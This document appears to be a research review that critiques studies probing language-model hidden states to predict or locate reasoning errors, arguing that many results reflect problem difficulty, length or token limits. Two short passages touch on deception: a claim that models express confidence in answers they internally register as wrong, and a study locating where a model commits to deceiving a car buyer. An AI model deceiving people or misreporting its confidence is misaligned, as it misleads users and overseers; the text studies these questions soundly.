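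But a classifier can pick the right answer without finding a faulty thought. It reads the states from which the model produces its answer, so it may only detect how settled that answer is. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) gets closer to labelling single thoughts by sampling continuations from each one and counting how many reach the reference answer. These labels still require the reference answer, though, and they don't measure validity.

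In very simple cases, researchers can see something like a reasoning step. Du and colleagues converted the hidden states into candidate answers at several points while the model worked on arithmetic problems with one-digit numbers. For (3 × 2) + 1, the top candidate was 6 after 32 and 48 passes and 7 after 64, as if the model had multiplied first and then added. For (8 − 2) + 2, the top candidate reached 6 and stayed there. The model seems to have taken a valid first step but not the second. A label based on the final answer marks the whole sequence as wrong, including that first step.

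## Probes that predict failure from the first step

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that hidden states at the end of the first step already predict fairly well whether the final answer will be wrong. A probe trained on final-answer labels may therefore respond to more than the mistakes in a trace. The paper concludes that models detect their own errors internally while expressing confidence in them. A simpler explanation is that the hidden states reflect from the start how hard the problem is for the model.

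### The probe and its rivals

Yuan and colleagues had nine open models solve competition problems from MATH-500 in numbered steps. They labeled each solution correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the reference, then fitted a logistic regression to predict that label from the hidden state of the solution's last token. They trained on 100 problems, chose the layer by cross-validation on those problems, and tested on 200 others. The probe therefore learns from ground-truth labels, which cover only whether the final answer is correct.

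The table gives the results on the held-out problems for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.95 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.72 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.72 |
| Probability of the text | 0.68 |
| Confidence the model states, from 1 to 5 | 0.67 |

The probe is the only score here trained on labels, and this is the model on which it did best. On the other four models with held-out results, it scored 0.85 (a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1), 0.81 (Llama-3.1-8B), 0.74 (Qwen2.5-7B) and 0.72 (Qwen2.5-1.5B). Yuan and colleagues give only cross-validation figures for the remaining four models, from 0.76 to 0.98, on the same problems they used to choose the layer. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cross-validation figure was 0.92, which is 0.20 higher than its score on new problems.

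The highest figure, 0.98, comes from a 72-billion-parameter model that solved only 33% of the problems, while models from the same family with 7 and 14 billion parameters solved 62% and 65%. The 512-token limit on the written reasoning is a more plausible cause of the largest model's low score than weaker mathematical ability, since a solution cut off at the limit counts as wrong. The last token of a cut-off solution falls in the middle of the working, while a finished solution ends with an answer line, so a probe could separate the two without detecting any mistake.

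Yuan and colleagues do not report how many solutions hit the token limit, but this problem occurs elsewhere. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that 60.6% of a model's answers to grade-school problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers the grading program could read were correct. Ten labelled problems were enough to train a probe on Qwen2.5-3B with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.92, which also suggests that the probe detects a very prominent signal.

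### Registering an error or recognising a hard problem

Yuan and colleagues tested 89 traces from Qwen2.5-3B. The hidden state at the end of the first step gave an AUROC of 0.79 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.84), and the hidden state at the end of the whole trace gave 0.80. They do not explain why these values are so much lower than the 0.95 above. If most of the 89 traces finished normally, the token limit could explain the difference.

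They say the signal is present before any error appears in the text. They did not label individual steps, so some first steps may contain mistakes, but the first step is sound in their own example of a wrong trace. A farmer has 52 cows that each give 5 litres of milk a day, and the question asks how much milk they give in a week. The model writes 52 × 5 = 260, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7. A validity detector should pass the first step, so a probe that flags steps like it is predicting what will happen later.

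A probe may predict failure from the first step because the model already has a faulty plan, such as treating a week as 30 days, and its hidden states reflect the fault before the text does. Or the probe may be detecting differences between the hidden states for easy and hard problems, since the model fails more often on the hard ones. Only the first explanation requires the model to represent anything about whether its reasoning is valid.

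Differences in problem difficulty alone could produce a very high AUROC, as they could for Du and colleagues' classifier. When Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems from Qwen2.5-3B, only 18 problems had both right and wrong answers. Suppose the model always solved 20 of the other 32 problems, never solved the remaining 12, and solved the 18 mixed ones half the time. A score that only ranked these three groups by difficulty would have an AUROC of 0.93.

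The main evidence against the difficulty reading comes from a classifier that Yuan and colleagues trained on the words of the first step, weighted by how rare they are (TF-IDF). It reached only 0.59. They interpret the gap of 0.20 as information in the model that its text doesn't reveal. But the classifier used only the first step, while the hidden state at the end of that step also contains information from the problem. The gap could therefore be information about the problem, which is visible in the prompt.

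Word counts also miss much of the information in the visible text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a TF-IDF classifier given a logic question and the first 48 tokens of reasoning scored 0.64, while the fine-tuned language model that did about as well as the probe scored 0.77.

Yuan and colleagues also asked the models to rate their confidence. The average was 4.87 out of 5 for correct traces and 4.55 for wrong ones, and 65% of wrong traces had both a confidence rating of at least 4 and a probe score above 0.5. Yuan and colleagues call these traces unfaithful, but the term fits only if the probe detects the model's awareness of an error. A model that is confident about its solution to a hard problem may be overconfident without hiding a mistake it has noticed.

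### Predicting success from the question alone

If difficulty explains the first-step result, a probe should do about as well before the model has written anything. Yuan and colleagues don't report this baseline, but others have tested such probes. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) read the hidden state at the end of the question in six models. They subtracted the average state for questions the model later got wrong from the average for those it got right, and scored new questions along the resulting direction. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, 2026) trained linear probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt.

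The table's last column gives the higher AUROC of two classifiers, one that uses only the question's text and one that uses only its length. The mathematics rows are averages over three datasets.

| Study | Questions and model | Probe | Text or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Trivia, six models | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | GSM8K, six models, trained on trivia | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |
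| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The first-step figure of 0.79 is well within the range for mathematics, so the probe could reach it without using anything in the step. On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe on five of the six models, so much of what predicts success is visible in the question. The near-chance results on GSM8K show that a direction learned from trivia does not transfer to arithmetic, but hidden states may still contain information about how hard an arithmetic problem is.

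*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) predicted human difficulty ratings for competition problems from hidden states, with a rank correlation of up to 0.88. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a program would pass its tests, so the study removed the linear effect of length from the hidden states before probing them.

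How well the question alone predicts correctness also depends on the task. In *HARISSA* (2026), a classifier that read only the question scored 0.74 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.53 on medical questions. Hidden states after the answer predicted correctness better than those before it, so the answer adds some information.

Difficulty here means difficulty for the particular model. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with ratings based on how students performed, but only at 0.40 to 0.64 with how often the model itself succeeded. The probes also predicted success less well when a model reasoned for longer. When the researchers raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, though a small neural network still reached 0.76. Extra reasoning presumably lets the model solve some of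 the problems that look hard at the start.

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) reports that a probe on Qwen3-8B predicted success on MATH problems with an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. David interprets this as internal self-assessment. Half of the 1,500 problems came from the two easiest levels, where the model solved 85.1%, and half from the two hardest, where it solved 32.1%. Predicting success only from which half a problem came from would give an AUROC of 0.77. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half.

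Even with these lower figures, the probe may mainly predict which solutions will be long rather than which contain mistakes. David stopped every solution at 512 tokens, when 566 of them were still unfinished. The accuracies imply about 621 wrong answers, so if none of those 566 had stated the right answer yet, they account for 91% of the errors.

### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

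Comparing solutions to the same problem removes the effect of difficulty. Yuan and colleagues did this for the problems where five sampled solutions included both right and wrong answers. The table gives the probe's average error score for solutions with right answers and for those with wrong answers, and the difference between the two averages as Cohen's d.

| Model | Mixed problems | Right solutions | Wrong solutions | d |
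|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

In three of the four models, the probe seems to separate right solutions from wrong ones when difficulty is held fixed. But the separation is much weaker than in the headline result. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, compared with 0.95 across problems. For the 14B model, the equivalent AUROC is 0.54. Yuan and colleagues describe the effects as ranging from d = 0.55 to 0.83, which leaves out the 14B model.

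The distilled reasoning model did even worse, with a d of −0.30. The probe rated correct solutions as slightly more error-like than incorrect ones, although with 14 mixed problems this could easily be chance (p = 0.447). Yuan and colleagues attribute the result to the small number of problems, but the 7B model had a d of 0.63 with only 13. The distilled model's probe scored 0.85 across problems, which is good evidence that it can rank problems, but there is no evidence that it can rank solutions to the same problem.

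This comparison also used complete solutions, so it does not show that the first step contains a signal beyond difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* comes closer to showing this, because its probe uses only the first 48 tokens of answers that have not stated a conclusion by that point. Across 1,164 logic questions, the probe scored 0.68, the same as a baseline that used token confidence and simple facts about the question. But in 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline.

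The probe therefore detects something other than difficulty early on, but it may not be detecting errors. In most pairs, the conclusion came sooner in the wrong answer than in the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly and only 52% of the others, so it may have been detecting that the model was about to answer hastily. A TF-IDF classifier did as well as the probe on these comparisons. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, which is indistinguishable from chance.

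The way the scores change along a trace gives mixed evidence on whether they reflect problem difficulty. In Qwen2.5-3B, Yuan and colleagues found the largest gap between right and wrong traces at the first step, as we would expect if the scores reflect difficulty. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38 over the trace. We would expect this growth if the hidden states reflect mistakes as they occur, but it could also come from the model hesitating or the working becoming longer.

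### Choosing, revising and steering

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the models' answers. Their simplest method was to sample several solutions and keep the one with the lowest error score. The table gives accuracy in percent with 12 solutions per problem.

| Model | Random choice | Probe | Majority vote | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56 | 62 | 75 | 88 |
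| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 70 | 75 | 91 |

They count this result as part of the evidence that the signal is not causal. But choosing among finished solutions changes nothing inside the model, so it tests only whether the probe can rank solutions to the same problem. On Qwen2.5-3B, choosing with the probe gained 6 of the 32 points available over a random choice, and on Qwen2.5-7B it did slightly worse than chance. A score based only on problem difficulty would do no better than chance, so I take this result as some of the best evidence for the difficulty interpretation.

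In the self-correction test, prompting the models to revise every solution lowered accuracy by three points on both models. When Yuan and colleagues used the reference answers to request revisions of only the wrong solutions, accuracy rose by just one point. A perfect error detector could have gained no more than that, so the test mostly measures how well these models revise.

Steering does change the computation. With u as the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, Yuan and colleagues replaced each hidden state h with

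h′ = h − α(h·u)u

Steering multiplies the state's component along u by 1 − α. At α = 1 the component disappears, and at larger values it changes sign. On Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was 53% without steering, 55% to 56% for α from 0.5 to 5, and 47% at α = 8. On Qwen2.5-7B, steering raised accuracy from 60% to at most 64%.

The formula makes these small changes hard to interpret. Suppose sound solutions have a component of −1 and faulty ones a component of +1. At α = 2, the two groups swap values. If the component affected the reasoning, steering would help the faulty solutions and harm the sound ones, and overall accuracy might hardly change. Subtracting a fixed amount from every state would make the effect easier to detect, as would reporting how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

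Finally, Yuan and colleagues tried activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. They copied states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace the state | 35% | 33% |
| Mix, 30% from the correct solution | 52% | 20% |
| Mix, 50% from the correct solution | 0% | 7% |
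| Subtract the error direction (α = 0.5) | 65% | 47% |

An equal mixture did much more damage than a full replacement. This would be surprising if the correct solution's state just couldn't help. Instead, the average of two states from different solutions may be unlike any state the model normally produces, so the text becomes incoherent regardless of what either state represents.

The last row includes the largest gain from any of these interventions, 14 points on Qwen2.5-7B, but Yuan and colleagues do not discuss it. The percentages for that model are exactly what 15 problems would give. If there were 15, the gain is two problems, which is too few to show whether subtracting the direction works.

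### What a failed intervention shows

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how well the computation is going but does not influence it. They may be right, but steering a model along a probe's direction can fail even when the property the probe detects has a causal role.

One reason is that a probe's weights partly cancel noise. Suppose faulty states are (1 + n, n) and sound ones are (−1 + n, n), where n is noise that varies from state to state. A good probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which gives 1 for faulty states and −1 for sound ones. Subtracting (1, −1), a step along the probe's direction, from a faulty state gives (n, n + 1), which the probe scores as sound. But the first entry has fallen by only 1, while the real difference between faulty and sound states is 2, so a later layer that uses this entry receives only half of the intended change.

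*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* measured this mismatch in its own probes. The median cosine similarity between the probe weights and the direction along which the two classes differ was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in another. Using that direction instead does not guarantee success, though. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including the difference between class averages, and none consistently improved the answers.

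Another reason is that a model may hold the same information in more than one place. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, studied how Gemma 3 27B judges its own answers to trivia questions. They used d′ to measure how well its verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0 meaning the verdicts were uninformative. Blanking out the answer lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring one hidden state, at the line break after the answer, raised it to 0.89.

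Restoring that state therefore recovers most of the model's ability to detect errors, yet removing it alone had no noticeable effect. When Kumaran and colleagues removed the state at the answer's last token, d′ at one layer fell to 0.82, and when they removed both states it fell to 0.31, so the two positions evidently carry overlapping information. At some later positions, a probe could read the model's coming verdict but restoring the state had no effect. This also supports Yuan and colleagues' point that a model may not use information that a probe can read.

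Kumaran and colleagues also chose a more suitable outcome. If a hidden state registers an error, the natural effect to look for is that the model reports the error or rechecks its work. Yuan and colleagues looked only for more correct answers. Removing a signal of error would not necessarily repair the reasoning, and removing a signal of difficulty would not make the problem easier, so the failures are consistent with the probe detecting either one. Zhao and colleagues did correct two arithmetic mistakes by changing single features, but those features were tied to a particular operation, not to error in general.

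### Reasoning states that recover the answer

Patching has worked much better in a different setup. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran each GSM8K question twice, once with written reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They copied the hidden state of one reasoning token into the last token of the second prompt and let the model continue. Without a patch, Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of the questions correctly from the second prompt. For 99.5% of questions, at least one patch produced the right answer, including nearly all the questions where the written reasoning had gone wrong.

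The 99.5% depends on a very generous search. Mehrafarin and colleagues tried every reasoning token at about half of the layers, or thousands of patches per question, and used the answer key to see whether any had worked. As a control, random vectors of the same size succeeded in only 20.7% of the places where a real patch had, so the content of the states matters.

That content need not be the solution. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning worked most often, and they were also the most likely to make the model write out full reasoning despite its instructions. When it did, 67% of its answers were right. Many successful patches may simply have started a fresh attempt at the problem, which could succeed even if the original attempt had failed.

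The November 2026 study *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* extended this to 25 tasks. For each question, it averaged the hidden states that had recovered the right answer when patched in, then subtracted half the average of those that had not. Turning the prompt's last hidden state towards the resulting direction raised the accuracy of direct answers from 46% to 85% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 86% on Qwen 2.5 7B. With written reasoning, the models scored 69% and 77%. Turning the state towards the average of the states that had failed to recover the right answer lowered accuracy to 9% and 16%.

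These results show that states from a reasoning trace can change the answer, although Yuan and colleagues' patches did not. The location of the patch may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues inserted their states into an attempted solution, where the surrounding text could conflict with them, while a state placed at the end of the prompt has no partial solution around it.

However, the two studies largely agree on the question of a general error signal. Yuan and colleagues steered every problem along one direction and gained little. The November study's gain also vanished when it averaged its directions over all the questions in a task, with accuracies of 46% and 50%. The directions that worked were specific to each question and might represent the answer itself or how to work it out. A model trained to predict the direction from the prompt gave no improvement either. The successful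 directions required the reference answer to the same question, so they could not help check reasoning about a problem whose answer is unknown.

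## Finding the step where a solution fails

Someone who knows that a solution is wrong still has to find where to repair it. The first error is not always the step that ruins the solution, because models sometimes notice a mistake and recover. Two studies from 2026 searched hidden states for these two different steps, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, report that the first error can be found from hidden states, sometimes almost perfectly. Subhnil and colleagues found that no single probe beat a rule based only on the length of the trace at locating the step that ruined the solution.

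### A jump away from the correct steps

Alvarez and Baheri treat a trace as a path with one point per step. Each point is the last layer's hidden state, averaged over the step's tokens. They expect correct steps to move along this path in similar ways and the first error to cause a jump. Later steps may drift back towards the region of correct steps even though they build on a mistake, so a detector has to catch the jump itself.

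They built two detectors, a teacher and a student. The teacher finds the centre of a trace by averaging the states of the steps labelled correct, then subtracts this centre from every state. It keeps 16 directions along which first errors stand out and correct steps vary little. Along these directions, it computes how far each step's state lies from the centre, how fast the states change from step to step, and how sharply their path turns. A small neural network converts these measurements into a probability of error.

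The teacher needs labels even at test time, because finding the centre requires the labels of the trace being tested. Alvarez and Baheri accept that nobody could deploy it, and they use it to measure how much signal the hidden states contain. They intend the student for actual use. Its only input is the hidden states of the complete trace, which it reads in both directions. It needs no labels at test time, but they train it on step labels and the teacher's outputs, and they use labelled validation traces to set its threshold.

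Alvarez and Baheri also prove that a simple threshold finds the first error if the jump is large enough. Suppose correct steps typically score μ, and the first error usually scores at least γ more. The threshold is halfway between, at μ + γ/2, and the theorem allows the measured scores to be off by up to γ/4. The method can then fail only if the scores are less accurate than that, if the first error makes too small a jump, or if an earlier correct step happens to rise by γ/4 or more. This gives

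P(right step) ≥ 1 − P(inaccurate scores) − P(small jump) − (earlier steps) × P(a correct step rises by γ/4)

If these three probabilities are 2%, 10% and 1%, the guarantee is 83% for a first error at step 6 and 68% for one at step 21. Long traces are harder because every correct step adds another chance of a false alarm.

The theorem assumes that first errors jump further than correct steps, which is the claim that most needs evidence. Alvarez and Baheri state that no such guarantee is possible for an error whose hidden states look like those of correct steps. In their plot of the teacher's directions, 83.9% of first errors lie more than one standard deviation from the correct steps, compared with 41.1% of later steps. They give no figure for the correct steps. If the plot shows a two-dimensional, bell-shaped cloud, about 61% of the correct steps would lie that far out too, which would make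 the 83.9% less striking than it looks.

### How labels leak into the teacher

The table gives the main results on the two mathematics datasets. "Located" is the percentage of traces in which the detector correctly identified the first error.

| Detector | ProcessBench, AUROC | Located | PRM800K, AUROC | Located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 68.7 | 0.99 | 88.4 |
| Student | 0.75 | 34.4 | 1.00 | 92.9 |
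| Linear probe | 0.68 | 24.4 | 0.91 | 68.8 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 46.3 | 0.55 | 43.8 |

The teacher's scores are weak evidence of a signal in the hidden states, because the centre is computed from the steps labelled correct, which leaks the labels into the scores. If the first error is at step 2, all later steps count as wrong, so step 1 is the only correct one. Step 1 is then its own centre, and its distance from the centre is 0 whatever the hidden states contain.

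More correct steps make the leak smaller but do not remove it. Suppose the hidden states were pure noise with a variance of 1 in every direction, and a trace had four correct steps. Each correct step pulls the centre towards itself, so its average squared distance from the centre would be 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 per direction. A wrong step does not affect the centre, so its average would be 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. Over 16 directions, distance alone would detect wrong steps with an AUROC of about 0.84, even though the states contain no information.

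The teacher also kept an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.92 when Alvarez and Baheri trained it on one language model and tested it on another. They conclude that the instability is intrinsic to reasoning errors, but the leak would transfer between models equally well. The leak is probably not the whole explanation, because the teacher scored only 0.59 on ProcessBench when they left it out of the training data, and a detector that relied entirely on the leak should have scored higher. Running the teacher on random vectors in place of hidden states would measure the size of the leak.

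### The student on familiar and new data

The student's near-perfect result on PRM800K may come from the position of the wrong step, which is usually the last one labelled in that dataset. A network that reads the trace in both directions can easily identify the last step, and can probably tell a solution that breaks off from one that ends with an answer. If Alvarez and Baheri kept only the labelled steps, the student could have scored this well without detecting anything about validity.

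The student's failure on new data fits this explanation. When trained on three other datasets and tested on PRM800K, it had an AUROC of 0.51 instead of 0.998 and located 9.7% of first errors instead of 92.9%. The student also did badly across language models, with AUROCs between 0.33 and 0.59. This result is less informative, because the entries of a hidden state have no shared meaning across models, so there is little reason to expect a network trained on one model's states to work on another's.

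On ProcessBench, the student had a much higher AUROC than token entropy but located fewer first errors. One reason is that every step after the first error counts as wrong, so rising along the trace improves a score's AUROC. Suppose there are 16 traces of eight steps each. Eight have no error, and the other eight have their first errors at steps 1 through 8, one trace for each step. A score equal to the step number would have an AUROC of 0.70, not far below the student's 0.75, but any fixed threshold would locate only one of the eight first errors. Alvarez and Baheri report no baseline that uses position or length.

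The location figures need a better baseline as well. Perplexity ranked the ProcessBench steps at close to chance (0.51) but still had a location score of 43.2%. This could happen if a detector gets credit for raising no alarm on an error-free trace. A detector that never raised an alarm would then also score respectably.

### The chance of recovery from a given point

Subhnil and colleagues looked for a different step. Their method uses the continuation value of a partial trace, which is the probability that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from there. They estimate this by cutting the trace after a step, letting the model continue several times and counting how many continuations end correctly. They run these continuations, or rollouts, from the problem itself, from each of the first two steps and from every second step after that, usually eight from each point and sometimes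 16.

This invented example shows a trace that ends with a wrong answer. For each step, the last row gives the highest success rate at that step or any later one.

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct continuations out of 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best rate from here on | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

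All eight continuations from step 4 failed, but the trace was still recoverable, because three succeeded from step 6. It became unrecoverable at step 8, the first step where the best success rate from that point on is 0.1 or below. An older rule picks the first step with the lowest success rate, which would be step 4. The two rules agreed on only 15% of the real traces from the 4-billion-parameter model and 13% of those from the 8-billion-parameter model.

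The best rate sorts wrong traces into three types:

- In a capability gap, it is at or below 0.1 from the start, so the model has almost no chance of solving the problem.
- In a trace lost at one step, it starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or below partway through. Subhnil and colleagues call such a trace a PIT.
- In a near miss, it stays above 0.1 to the end, although this particular attempt gave a wrong answer.

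They applied this to 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. For the 8B model, about 53% of the wrong traces were capability gaps, 38% failed at one step and 9% were near misses.

No one has to judge individual steps to produce these labels, but counting the correct continuations requires a known answer to every problem. The labels are also noisy. If the model has a 20% chance of success from some point, eight independent attempts will all fail about 17% of the time, and the point will look hopeless. Each continuation also stopped after 4,096 tokens, although the original traces could run to about 16,000, so some early points may have looked hopeless only because the continuations reached the token limit.

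### Recognising the type of failure

The probe that Subhnil and colleagues trained on final answers had an AUROC of 0.81 on both models, only slightly above the 0.78 and 0.77 of the classifier that used features of the text. They had decided in advance that a gain below 0.05, such as this one of about 0.035, would not count as evidence that a probe uses information in the hidden states. Still, adding the probe's score to the text features raised the text classifier's AUROC by about 0.04.

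The next table gives the percentage of wrong traces that the probe missed, meaning that it put the chance of a correct answer at 50% or more.

| Type of failure | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72 | 80 |
| Lost at one step | 71 | 81 |
| Near miss | 49 | 47 |

The high miss rates are partly due to the cutoff. About 83% of the 8B model's traces are correct, so a well-calibrated probe of moderate accuracy will seldom put a trace's probability of being correct below 50%. Raising the cutoff would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms.

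The difference between the types is harder to dismiss because it remained after the study controlled for the success rate at the start, the length of the trace, the position of the answer and the difficulty of the problem. The probe still missed lost traces more often than near misses, by 12.5 percentage points at 8B and 3.7 at 4B. A model that can no longer recover may be more settled on its answer than one that still could. The study does not test this, but it would mean that the probe is least useful for the traces where the model is most firmly wrong.

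At 8B, the original probe gave a random lost trace a higher score than a random near miss 76% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe that reads the same hidden states, but they used the success rates of wrong traces instead of their final answers. This probe scored the lost trace higher only 40% of the time, so the original probe's result doesn't show that the model's hidden states represent lost traces as more likely to be correct than near misses.

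By definition, continuations from the end of a near miss sometimes succeed, while those from the end of a lost trace almost never do. Training on success rates therefore trains a probe to score near misses higher. The second probe also processes each trace in both directions and uses a different training schedule, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal. Still, probes can produce either order from the same hidden states, so a probe's ranking of failures is not evidence of a ranking inside the model.

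One classifier did beat the best baseline without hidden states by the required 0.05 AUROC. It used transcoder features from a finished wrong trace to tell whether the model lacked the ability to solve the problem or went wrong at a single step. At 8B it reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the baseline. At 4B its advantage was 0.049, just below the threshold. The classifier could help someone decide whether another attempt is worth making, but only after they know that the answer is wrong.

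### A rule that uses only length

Traces tend to be lost late. The median position is 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model, so a sensible baseline always guesses a late step. For a trace with L steps, the rule is

predicted step = f × (L − 1), rounded to a whole number

With f = 0.75, it picks step 15 of a 21-step trace. Subhnil and colleagues fitted f on other problems and counted a guess as right if it fell within two steps of the labelled step.

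| Model | Probe | Probe's guesses right | Length rule's guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Trained on the losing step itself | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 8B | Trained on success rates | 42.9% | 50.3% |

The 4B probe read the whole finished trace and failed to beat the length rule in any of ten runs. The average difference was tiny and its interval included zero, so the probe was no better than the rule, but the result doesn't show that it was worse. At 8B, the probe was clearly worse. At both sizes, its predicted success rates were less accurate than predicting zero at every step.

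Some results suggest that the probes use information beyond length. On roughly a third of the traces, either the 4B probe or the rule found the failing step and the other missed it, and each succeeded in about half of these cases. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one weighting of the training loss. Under the other weighting, the gain was 1.7 points and could have been chance.

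Subhnil and colleagues also tested an idea close to the jump idea, measuring how far each step's hidden state was from those of correct solutions to the same problem. This distance had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.56 for identifying the step where a solution fails, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for the step's position alone.

Better data might still change these results. Because of an alignment problem, the hidden state stored for the final step came from an earlier step in about half of the traces. The labels are also unstable. One collection of rollouts marked 815 traces as lost at one step, but another collection gave 84 of them a different failure type. Subhnil and colleagues think noisy labels are the greater limitation. They tested only one family of models and leave open the possibility that a different probe could find the step.

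Searching with rollouts scored far higher, finding the losing step within two steps in 80.4% of cases. The search reads the success rate at every second step, then narrows down the interval where the trace was lost. Because the same stored success rates define the losing step, the 80.4% measures how well reading some of those rates reproduces the result of reading them all. The search also needs the reference answer to grade each continuation. Anyone with that answer can already see that the trace is wrong, and the search can't be run on a problem whose answer is unknown.

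Late turning points also occur outside mathematics. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) used 50 continuations per point to find where a model becomes committed to deceiving someone, for example about a used car's defects. Single sentences that raised the chance of deception by more than 30 percentage points came, on average, 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. The rules of each simulated situation determined whether an outcome was deceptive, so labeling required no reference answers or human judges. A detector for such sentences should also have to beat a rule based on length.

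### Valid steps that ruin a solution

A valid step can still be the one that makes a solution likely to fail. Suppose a model must add the whole numbers from 1 to 200. Half of its continuations use the formula 200 × 201/2 and get 20,100. In one attempt, it writes, "Add the numbers one at a time: 1 + 2 = 3." This step is correct, but suppose the model nearly always makes a mistake somewhere in such a long sum, so only 5% of continuations from this point succeed. The solution became likely to fail at this step, although the first error may come a hundred additions later.

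A model that rechecks its work can also recover from an invalid step like the first one in the pen trace. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) makes the same point about models that can backtrack.

The two main studies can therefore both be right. In the addition example, Subhnil and colleagues would count it as a miss if a perfect detector of first errors flagged the slip, while Alvarez and Baheri would count it as a false alarm if a perfect detector of lost traces flagged the decision to add one number at a time. The studies also divide traces into steps differently. A step of at least 400 tokens, as in Subhnil and colleagues' data, can contain both a mistake and its correction.

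But the positive result isn't secure just because nothing contradicts it. Alvarez and Baheri's student has not been compared with the length rule, the baseline that outperformed Subhnil and colleagues' probes. Fitting that rule to first errors in ProcessBench would take little work and would show how much of the student's performance can be explained by position.

*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first visible inconsistency may result from a mistake in an earlier step. A detector that flags the first suspicious step could therefore correctly report that a solution contains an error but direct the user to the wrong step.

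### Other ways to find a bad step

Training on labelled steps can improve on the fixed formula of Chain-of-Embedding, which did poorly on single steps. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network on the same kind of distances and angles between layers for each step of a medical answer. A GPT model that could see the correct answer labelled the steps, and two graduate students checked some of the labels. On new medical questions, the network's AUROC was 0.74 and 0.75 on two models, compared with 0.66 and 0.60 for the better Chain-of-Embedding score. The labels mark false factual claims, so the network learned to detect false steps more than invalid ones. A true conclusion that does not follow from the earlier steps would count as correct.

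*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* comes closer to the hard version of the problem because it trains with neither step labels nor final answers. It trains on the probabilities that a language model assigns to a plus or a minus sign after each step. Suppose the probabilities of a plus are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 for three steps. The score for a first error at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the score for no error is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.16. The method scores many traces together, which makes the judgements more reliable, and trains a second copy of the model to find the first errors that score highest.

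On ProcessBench, this raised the F1 score from 49.8 to 58.3 on grade-school problems and from 26.6 to 39.8 on Omni-MATH, compared with using the same model's probabilities one trace at a time. F1 combines accuracy on faulty traces with accuracy on error-free ones, so a detector that never flags an error scores 0. However, the method reads a finished trace as text and does not use the hidden states of the model that wrote it. It also repeats any mistake that the judging model makes consistently.

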